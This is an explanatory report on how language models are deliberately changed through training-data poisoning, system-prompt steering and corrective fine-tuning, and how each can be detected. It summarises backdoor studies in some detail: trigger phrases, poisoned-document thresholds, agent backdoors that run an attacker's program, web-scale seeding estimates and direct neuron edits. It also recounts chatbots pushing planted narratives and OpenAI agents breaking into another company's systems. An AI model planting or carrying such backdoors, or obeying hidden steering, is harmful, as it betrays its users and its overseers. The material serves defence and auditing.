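# Poisoning, prompt steering and corrective fine-tuning: how deliberate changes to language models differ and how they are detected

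## Where a language model's behaviour comes from and what counts as a deliberate change

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its answers, tone and refusals depend on several rounds of training and on the instructions it receives during use. People also change this behaviour deliberately. Some introduce a behaviour through the training data, some give the finished model a hidden instruction, and developers routinely train a finished model further to correct a fault. The results can look alike from the outside, but they need very different remedies. An operator can delete an instruction in a minute, whereas a behaviour introduced through the training data stays in the model until someone finds it and trains it out, or discards the model.

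### How a model comes to behave as it does

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it like this for a token *i* with logit *z*:

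P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here *T*, the temperature, is a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The program draws one token at random according to these next-token probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is why an unmodified model can answer the same question in two different ways. Suppose somebody asks how to boil an egg, and after the first sentence of the reply only three tokens are possible, "Then" with a logit of 3, "Keep" with 2 and "Whales" with 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. If something raises the logit of "Whales" to 2, the probabilities become about 58, 21 and 21 per cent, and about one reply in five continues with "Whales". Nearly every change in what a model writes comes about through a shift in these probabilities, whatever caused it.

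A model's logits depend on two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the numbers learned in training that fix how a model turns input into output. They stay the same from one question to the next, and anyone who has the file that stores them can open it. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) gives the dimensions of six models. The one labelled 7B actually has about nine billion weights, stored at two bytes each in an 18-gigabyte file. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input, and they exist only while the model runs. In the 7B model, a list of 4,096 numbers represents each token, and each of the 36 layers revises the list. If "egg" and "whale" are single tokens, each has about 147,000 activations, counting only this list, and the values differ between the two words. The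 model computes 250,624 logits from the final version of the list, one for each token in its vocabulary.

Before training, a model's weights are random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Pretraining has the model predict each next token in a huge quantity of text and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, and may well follow a question with three more questions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of more selective material and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the models to long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days, and training it to reason through requests and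 answer them took about nine days.

The first of those later stages is instruction tuning, in which the model learns to answer requests by training on examples paired with good answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes two ways to do this. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model to score answers as people would, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In the newer one, direct preference optimisation, they train the language model on the pairs themselves. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and training favours whatever worked. Ettinger and colleagues took a single base model through these stages in different ways, producing one version that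 writes out its reasoning before it answers and another that answers immediately.

Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a habit learned early can last into the finished model. The final weights contain no record of where a habit came from. The stages can also overlap. Well before the assistant stages, the K2 Team mixed records of models carrying out tasks into the training data, and Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instructions and worked reasoning.

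Fine-tuning is the general word for further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Instruction tuning is one case; a hospital that trains a downloaded model on its own discharge letters is another. Full fine-tuning may alter every weight. A cheaper variant, LoRA, adds a small low-rank correction to the weight matrices and leaves the original numbers fixed. Take a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces it with

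W′ = W + BA

where *B* has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, 65,536 numbers in all, or 0.4 per cent of the original. "Low-rank" means that the correction can push the matrix's output along no more than eight directions, each a fixed pattern over the 4,096 numbers. Developers can ship *A* and *B* as a separate small file or add the product into *W*, after which the download looks like any other set of weights.

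The remaining influences on a model's behaviour act when somebody uses it. The operator (whoever runs the service) places a system prompt before the conversation, usually unseen by the user. The model receives the system prompt and the user's messages as a single sequence of tokens. The prompt changes the model's activations, and therefore the probabilities of its output tokens, without changing its weights. A single sentence in the system prompt can therefore change every reply in the conversation.

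### What counts as a deliberate change

In this report, a deliberate modification is a change that someone makes on purpose to how a deployed model behaves, whether through its weights, its instructions or its running state. (An operator can change the running state by, for example, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model writes.) The change counts even if it was unauthorised. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began giving users of X a set line on a political topic. VentureBeat carried xAI's explanation that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation. xAI had blamed a rogue employee for an earlier episode that February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). Both changes were deliberate because a person made each of them to get a certain behaviour, even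 though the company had not wanted either.

This definition excludes accidents and ordinary fluctuations in a model's output. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the probabilities in the replies fluctuated around their averages. They attribute such fluctuation to other requests being processed on the same hardware at the same time and to differences between machines. The definition also excludes a user's own requests. Someone who asks for a whale fact with every recipe changes the probabilities as much as a hidden instruction could, but knows what caused the change.

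A decline in a model's behaviour can have both deliberate and accidental causes. In spring 2026 users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three causes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug then deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions instead of just once. The company had also added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and one evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop as a result. Users saw all this as one general, patchy decline. Under the definition, the bug was an accident and the line about length was a deliberate modification, even though nobody intended the damage to coding. Lowering the reasoning was also deliberate, but it was a change of setting that involved no training or written instruction,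 so it does not clearly fit any of the kinds of modification that people most often discuss.

Those kinds are three, and an assistant that works whales into its answers can illustrate them all.

- Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. Here someone has slipped answers with whale remarks into a dataset that the developer used, and the assistant now brings up whales of its own accord.
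- In prompt steering, an operator changes a model's behaviour through its system prompt, with the weights untouched. The assistant brings up whales because a hidden line tells it to.
- Corrective fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to remove or reduce an unwanted behaviour. The assistant used to bring up whales, and its developer trained it on whale-free answers until it stopped.

Developers routinely make the last kind of change. For example, the K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks left its small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so it added a brief round of preference training on pairs drawn from the models' own looping output.

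If a user asks about eggs and gets an answer about whales, the user cannot tell whether the model was poisoned or steered by a prompt, because the text may be the same word for word. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) illustrate this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They had one model write answers full of references to whales under a hidden system prompt, then trained a second model on those answers without showing it the prompt.

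Software that reads only text has the same difficulty. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined two published tests that use a model's replies to decide whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. When the researchers added a system prompt to the genuine model, the tests wrongly reported a substitute in 67 and 53 per cent of cases. Their own test, which looks at which of several equivalent tools a model picks for a task, was wrong in 7 per cent. They measured this on only five models, all small enough to run locally. Because their test works by being insensitive to system prompts, it can't be used to detect whether one is present.

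### Who wants to know, and what they can look at

Four sorts of people have a reason to tell the kinds apart, and they start from very different positions.

| | Weights and activations | Next-token probabilities | System prompt | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads open weights | all | all | writes it | rarely |
| Customer of a served model | none | at best the top few | own part only | none |
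| Outside auditor | by agreement, often none | by agreement | by agreement | by agreement |
| Developer checking its own pipeline | all | all | all | all |

People who download a model and run it themselves control all of its input, so they need not worry about a stranger's hidden prompt, only about changes to the weights. If the version from before the suspected change is also public, they can compare the two. Petrowitsch and colleagues group the existing methods by whether they compare weights, activations or output probabilities. A difference alone does not show whether a poisoner or the developer introduced it, and the training data that could show this are seldom public.

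Customers of a served model are the worst placed to tell whether and how it has been changed. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), providers add default system prompts, usually without documenting them, and a customer cannot tell from any single reply that a provider is passing some requests to a cheaper model. Token probabilities would help, but Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return any. Those that do cover only a few tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists documented maximums of 20 tokens for OpenAI and Google and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen models, out of vocabularies that can exceed 250,000. Even with so few probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They did not try to distinguish new weights from a new system prompt, since either can disrupt a customer's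 application.

The terms for an auditor's level of access to a model are not fully settled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use three levels. Black-box access means sending questions and reading replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as probabilities and some activations. White-box access provides all the activations and the means to retrain the model however the auditor likes. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), by contrast, grey-box access means having the logs and the system prompts in force but not the weights, as a company does when it builds a product on someone else's model. An auditor with "grey-box access" might therefore have the system prompt but no probabilities, or the reverse.

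The training data and the system prompt would most directly distinguish poisoning from prompt steering, but neither is part of the model. Charnock and colleagues list them separately, as information that a company may disclose. They put the system prompt at the least demanding level of disclosure and searches of the training data at the most demanding. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to data, code and documentation.

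The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, where evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The only outside investigators were three researchers, who had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. The paper also cites an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team restricted to ordinary queries did not. This suggests that greater access helps, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered. In the paper's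 own experiments on detecting whether a model's reply is a lie, access to one hidden layer made the crucial difference and further layers added little, so auditors may not need full access.

A developer can, at least in principle, inspect everything that shapes a model's behaviour, which helped OpenAI to find out why its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a first check of verbal tics, after the launch of GPT-5.1, caused little alarm. The company found a link to the cause only months later, when it analysed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt, accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The habit was also in the weights, and so was not only a result of prompt steering, because during training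 the mentions had grown by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. The cause was a reward for playful style in the personality training, which had scored answers that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that the company audited. Nobody had introduced the habit deliberately. An outsider who saw only the replies could have found that mentions of goblins were increasing, but would have had to guess why and whether the change was deliberate.

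Despite its full access, OpenAI began looking for verbal tics only after users complained about an overfamiliar tone. This fits the observation in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that people outside a company often encounter behaviour that its controlled tests miss. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun, so for that model the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo reported that the instruction barred mentions of goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

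## Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning occurs when someone alters training data, the model acquires a behaviour that its developer did not intend, and training stores that behaviour in the weights. Anyone who copies the model file therefore copies the behaviour too. OpenAI's goblins also got into the weights through training, but they were not a case of data poisoning because nobody had tampered with the data.

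Researchers use the word "poisoning" loosely. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) proposes "data poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker only supplies altered data, which the victim then trains on, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker interferes with the training itself and hands over the finished model. The distinction matters to investigators because a victim of data poisoning has the altered examples somewhere in its files, whereas a victim of model poisoning may never have had them.

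*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) broadens the term in another way by including a scenario with no attacker. A company wants a politically balanced model for editing news articles, but it curates its training articles imperfectly and ends up with a model that leans to one side. Under the definition above, this is an accident. It would be poisoning if a propagandist had slipped the same articles into the dataset, even though the resulting model could be identical.

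### Damage, bias and backdoors

The crudest aim is to make the model worse. In image classification, where much of the vocabulary comes from, an attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label. The nearest equivalent in a language model is general deterioration. For example, if someone scrambles the recipes in a dataset, a cooking assistant trained on it gives bad advice about all kinds of dishes. A developer who tests the model before release has a good chance of noticing.

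A bias is a consistent slant that doesn't depend on a special condition. For example, an assistant might recommend one brand of pan whenever pans come up. Users encounter such a bias often, and testers will too if they think to ask about pans.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger phrase appears. The model file contains no malicious program for a virus scanner to find, and the model behaves normally under almost all other conditions. For example, a backdoored cooking assistant might give ordinary recipes unless the user mentions a particular lighthouse, and then write about whales instead.

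The earliest triggers in language models were fixed strings, often a few meaningless letters. Fendley and colleagues distinguish these from "meta-triggers", which depend on a concept or on the form of the text, such as an unusual sentence structure. Many different inputs can satisfy a meta-trigger, so a list of suspicious strings is little help in finding one.

If a topic can be a trigger, the boundary between a bias and a backdoor is blurry, because a slant against one politician also appears only in answers about that politician. In practice it matters whether the condition is hidden. Any tester interested in politics will ask about a president, but hardly any will ask about a lighthouse, so a backdoor triggered by lighthouses is more likely to be missed.

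Bowen and colleagues tried to train both a bias and a backdoor into OpenAI's models, using fine-tuning sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 2 per cent, or 100, were harmful. For the bias, the harmful examples were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. For the backdoor, they were programs with a security flaw, given in response to prompts that stated the year as 2025 instead of 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum bias score after five passes through the data. Most of the models did not learn the backdoor at all, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree.

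The different results may not mean that backdoors are harder to plant than biases, because the harmless examples in the two datasets also differed. In the bias set, they were passages from books, which had little to do with Biden. In the backdoor set, they were secure programs written for requests that differed from the unsafe ones only in the year. The model was therefore trained on dozens of safe programs for every unsafe one, and had to distinguish the two cases by a single digit.

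### Why a few examples can be enough

Training makes each next token in the data slightly more probable, so a planted habit has to compete with everything in the clean data that points the other way. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 ordinary recipes and someone adds 250 that mention whales. A model that reproduces the frequencies it has seen will mention whales in

250 / 100,250 ≈ 0.25 per cent

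of its recipes, which hardly anyone would notice. Now suppose that all 250 also contain an odd word that appears nowhere else in the data. Among texts with that word, the share that mention whales is

250 / 250 = 100 per cent

and among the rest it is zero. Adding another million ordinary recipes would reduce the first figure to about 0.02 per cent and leave the second where it was. The clean data contain no evidence about what should follow the odd word, so nothing in them corrects the association, and the model can learn it without changing how it answers anyone else. Real training is less tidy than this. A model needs to see the pairing often enough for it to stick, which is why a minimum number of examples exists at all.

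Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a second copy of the model on the lists, because earlier work had found that a trait can pass between models with the same starting weights through seemingly unrelated data. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones raised the rate to at most 4 per cent.

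They explain this with a simple regression model, in which training has to decide how much of the trait to attribute to the task (writing lists) and how much to the trigger (the name). In the poisoned examples the two always occur together. To take some invented numbers, suppose the task registers with strength 3 and the trigger with strength 1, and training looks for multipliers *a* and *b* such that

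3a + b = 1

Infinitely many pairs fit. Regularisation, a pressure in training towards small weights, favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The task then accounts for nine-tenths of the trait. Clean examples of the same task, with neither the name nor the trait, add a further condition:

3a = 0

Now *a* must be 0 and *b* must be 1, and the trigger accounts for everything. A model that has learned to associate German with number lists answers ordinary questions in English, while one that associates it with the name Michael may answer in German wherever that name appears.

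The same thing happened without a German-speaking teacher. Clarke and colleagues trained two small models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets a name that went out of use after the 1830s. At most 10 per cent of the models' later answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. When the training data also included 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names, the figure rose to 72 per cent for one model and 77 per cent for the other. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

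### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data the attacker controlled. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of a pretraining corpus. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the attacker must poison more text to attack a larger model, because larger models train on more text. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

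In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, which an influential scaling study had found to be the most efficient amount. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, received either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

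They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which summarises how improbable the tokens in a text are:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln P(token) )

where *n* is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the two. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents did not work at any size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

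"Near-constant" fits the number of documents needed better than the strength of the result. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows that with 250 documents, the smallest model finished with a rise of about 240, while the others finished with 400 or more. With 500 documents, the four sizes were close together.

Two further experiments support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing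 the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

The study does not establish that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt a commercial assistant. The behaviour in the pretraining experiments was harmless and very simple, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant flawed code or bypass safety training. The researchers also tested the models straight after pretraining, without the later stages that produce an assistant. The largest model was of moderate size and was trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas Olmo 3, described above, was trained on up to 5.9 trillion, nearly 23 times as many. No model with more than 2 billion weights was trained on more than the standard amount of text per weight.

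Later experiments with more harmful behaviours needed more poisoned text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then trained them further on clean data to act as agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned (about half a million documents), the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. The figure was 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string placed in unrelated material.

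Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with the rare string and only in single runs. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the finished agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. With twenty times as many, it did so on 0.8 per cent, a drop they attributed to noise. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was real. However, it was far weaker than the gibberish backdoor.

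The file path also shows that a trigger can look ordinary. It presumably worked because the clean text contained little that would weaken the link between such paths and the command. Users can include the path in their own requests, so an attacker doesn't have to plant anything once the agent is in use. An operator can't strip such paths from the input without making the agent less useful.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in a model with 4 billion weights. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Above the threshold, adding more did not make the backdoor stronger. The clean examples kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger, which fits the regression account.

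A fixed percentage therefore looks like the wrong measure, but no universal number has replaced it. The threshold depends on the behaviour, the stage of training and the model. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models of between 1.5 and 72 billion weights on poisoned data, and found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour faster, with Google's Gemma 2 series as a probable exception. The number of poisoned examples doesn't determine the effect by itself either, since the same 5,000 lists of numbers had no effect in one dataset and a large effect in another. Souly and colleagues may have seen little influence from clean data because, for every harmful request that contained the trigger and was answered, their fine-tuning sets already included one that lacked the trigger and was refused.

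### Where the poison enters

Pretraining data are open to the largest number of people, because much of the text comes from the public web. Getting a document into the corpus is another matter. Anthropic argued in its summary that attackers were limited mainly by access to the data, and much less by how many examples they could write. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts a figure on that access. It estimates that text planted in the comments on a web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of surviving collection and filtering. To get 250 documents into a corpus, somebody would have to reach

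250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000

pages. This is a lot of pages for one person, but the paper considers it feasible with automation.

Instruction tuning uses much smaller datasets, which developers usually assemble themselves, so an attacker needs closer access to the developer. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate outside contractors, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less. An attacker could also poison publicly shared datasets. Souly and colleagues cite an early experiment that used only 100 poisoned instruction examples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

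Preference training depends on whoever supplies the comparisons between answers. An attacker at this stage changes which of two answers is marked as better. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the altered comparisons directly, while the older method uses them to train a reward model, which then guides the language model's training. Souly and colleagues cite successful attacks on both methods, but say that earlier studies of later-stage poisoning did not examine how the result varies with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Those studies therefore provide no equivalent of the 250-document figure.

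| Stage | Who could alter the data | How far the result could spread | How diluted the trace should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | anyone whose text a web crawl collects | every model built on the base model | most diluted |
| Instruction tuning | contractors, dataset publishers, insiders | the tuned model and its descendants | least diluted |
| Preference training | people who rank answers, data suppliers, insiders | the same models, possibly across many topics | uncertain, because the effect can be indirect |

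The middle columns need some qualification. Poison in a base model can reach every assistant that other companies build on it, but only if it survives their further training (see the section on corrective fine-tuning). A small fine-tuning set can also have broad effects on a single model, as in the bird names example. At the preference stage, the goblins example suggests how far the effects of a faulty reward can spread beyond the personality it was meant for.

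The last column gives expectations based on proportions. In the largest model of the 250-document study, about one training token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document, and all the other tokens changed the weights too. The developer would have to repeat all of pretraining to get an unpoisoned version for comparison. In a fine-tuning run with 1,000 poisoned examples and 3,181 clean ones, nearly a quarter of the examples are poisoned, and the model from before the run usually still exists. Comparing the two versions should therefore show much less unrelated change.

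A poisoned behaviour can be strong even when its trace is diluted. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one, and that no more than 0.06 per cent of samples without the trigger contained the malicious command. The backdoor was barely visible in the base model, which had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It appeared after instruction tuning on clean data. Testing the base model with the right trigger could therefore have missed the backdoor, and anyone who found it in the finished agent might have blamed the wrong dataset. Banerjee, in the newsletter of the compute policy team at the research group IAPS, says that poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model".

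### Datasets and checkpoints from other people

Companies that build on other people's models and data take on the risk of tampering at every earlier stage. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The day before, Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) described Lazarus, a method in which the company's researchers planted a backdoor by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small computing units inside the model). They did no training and altered no data, so Lazarus is not data poisoning, although the resulting model could behave just like a poisoned one. Microsoft had not seen attackers use it.

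Microsoft advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its stated base model, before deployment and after each update. This is a good defence against someone who edits a model between its developer and its user, but it is less useful against poisoned data. If the poison entered during pretraining, the base model already contains it, and the comparison will not reveal it. If it entered through a fine-tuning set, the comparison will show a change, but that change came from an ordinary training run and may look like the result of any other fine-tuning.

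The rest of the advice applies even if the backdoor is never found. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic, and having a person approve risky actions such as running commands. Hu and colleagues recommend taking pretraining text from trusted sources and screening it, but they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document to be of much use.

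## Steering a model through its system prompt

Data poisoning takes effect only after a model is trained on the altered data. An operator who wants a cooking assistant to bring up whales can instead add one sentence to its system prompt, and the next reply may well mention them. Usually the operator steers a model this way, but an intruder or an employee acting without permission may also do so.

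### How a line of text changes the answers

Whenever a layer revises a token's list of numbers, part of the revision is a step called attention, in which the model updates the list with information from the tokens before it. For every token it computes three further lists from the current one: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, which gives each of them a score, and the softmax turns the scores into shares. The model then adds up the values in those proportions:

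output_t = Σ_s a_ts v_s, where a_ts = e^(q_t·k_s / √d) / Σ_r e^(q_t·k_r / √d)

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the number of entries in a query, and *s* and *r* run over the tokens up to and including token *t*.

A toy example has four tokens. Three come from a recipe and have scores of 1 (after the division by √d), and the fourth comes from a system prompt line about whales and has a score of 2. The whale token's share is

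e² / (e² + 3e) ≈ 47.5 per cent

Suppose the line's value would raise the logit of "Whales" by 4.2 if the line received 100 per cent of the attention. At 47.5 per cent, the logit rises by about 2, which in the boiled egg example raised the chance of a whale from 3.5 to about 21 per cent. If the operator deletes the line, the recipe tokens get all the attention and the chance falls back to 3.5 per cent. An actual model repeats this process many times in every layer and transforms the results in between, so nobody can work out a line's effect from a single attention share.

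A language model processes each token using only the text up to that point. The system prompt comes first, so it can influence every later token, but what the user writes does not change the values the model computes for the prompt. A provider can therefore compute those values once and reuse them in every conversation that opens with the same text, so even a long prompt adds little computation.

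Developers train models to rank an operator's text above a user's, because the attention formula doesn't do so itself. The service's software puts marker tokens around each part of the input to show where it came from, and the later training stages can include conversations in which the operator and user want different things and the preferred answer follows the operator. Operators get priority because an operator, such as a bank that builds an assistant, has accepted the developer's terms and knows what the product is for, whereas a user could be anyone, and a user's message may contain text pasted from a stranger's web page. Developers set limits for operators too, so a model may refuse a system prompt that asks for something harmful.

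Training a model to rank the system prompt above user messages creates only a strong tendency, and users sometimes get round it. Text without the operator's label can also steer a model. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) tested instructions placed either in the system prompt field or directly before the user's question, and blunt instructions worked in both positions. The users' questions did not contradict the instructions, so these tests don't show how much the label matters when the two conflict.

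### What sets prompt steering apart

Guo and Cai point out that most interfaces to language models keep no memory between requests. The application therefore has to send the system prompt every time, so an edit or deletion takes effect with the next request. Adding a line takes only the time to write it and a few extra tokens per request. Yet Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PBS (2025) that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

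The prompt can also differ between users. Only people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality got the prompt for it. In 2024 Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in the model's input could use these details to make Grok give one named person a false answer. Two users may therefore see different behaviour from identical weights. An operator can also write a condition into the prompt, so that the model behaves differently when a user mentions a lighthouse, for example, and from the outside this looks like a backdoor.

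Steering a model through its system prompt does not change the weight file. The file's checksum, a short fingerprint that a program computes from it, will be the same before and after, and comparing each checkpoint with its base model, as Microsoft advises, will show no difference.

Deleting the system prompt fully removes the behaviour only in new conversations. In an ongoing conversation, the assistant's earlier remarks about whales are still part of the input and can influence later replies, as the prompt did.

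### Grok's three prompt episodes in 2025

In February 2025, several X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt that told the chatbot to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had added it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Users were able to spot it because xAI let them read the prompt.

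The change in May was harder to identify. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) dates it to 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. That day, people who asked Grok about video games, baseball or the name of a streaming service got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true and received much the same reply. She concluded that somebody had hard-coded the reply, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points. Fine-tuning can produce such repetition too, but a fault that starts overnight and stops within about a day fits a prompt change better.

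xAI confirmed this late on Thursday, in a statement that IT-Online reproduces. The company named nobody and did not quote the text. The best-known account of the wording comes from Grok, whose replies, as Fortune (2025) reported, referred to an instruction to "accept the narrative" of white genocide. A model can invent an instruction as easily as any other fact, so this is weak evidence. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. Engadget adds that the company was also setting up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

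The worst episode came less than two months later, on 8 July, when the bot posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that feeds the bot restored a set of instructions that the company had retired. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then disabled the bot temporarily.

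xAI looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. It found that three lines were responsible, a result the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. One line described the bot as blunt and unafraid to offend politically correct people. The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to write engaging replies that sounded human. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, they led the bot to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever the users in a thread had already expressed, including hate speech.

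If xAI's account is right, the July episode does not meet the definition of a deliberate modification, because nobody meant to bring those lines back, even though somebody had once written them on purpose. The May episode worked the same way but does meet the definition.

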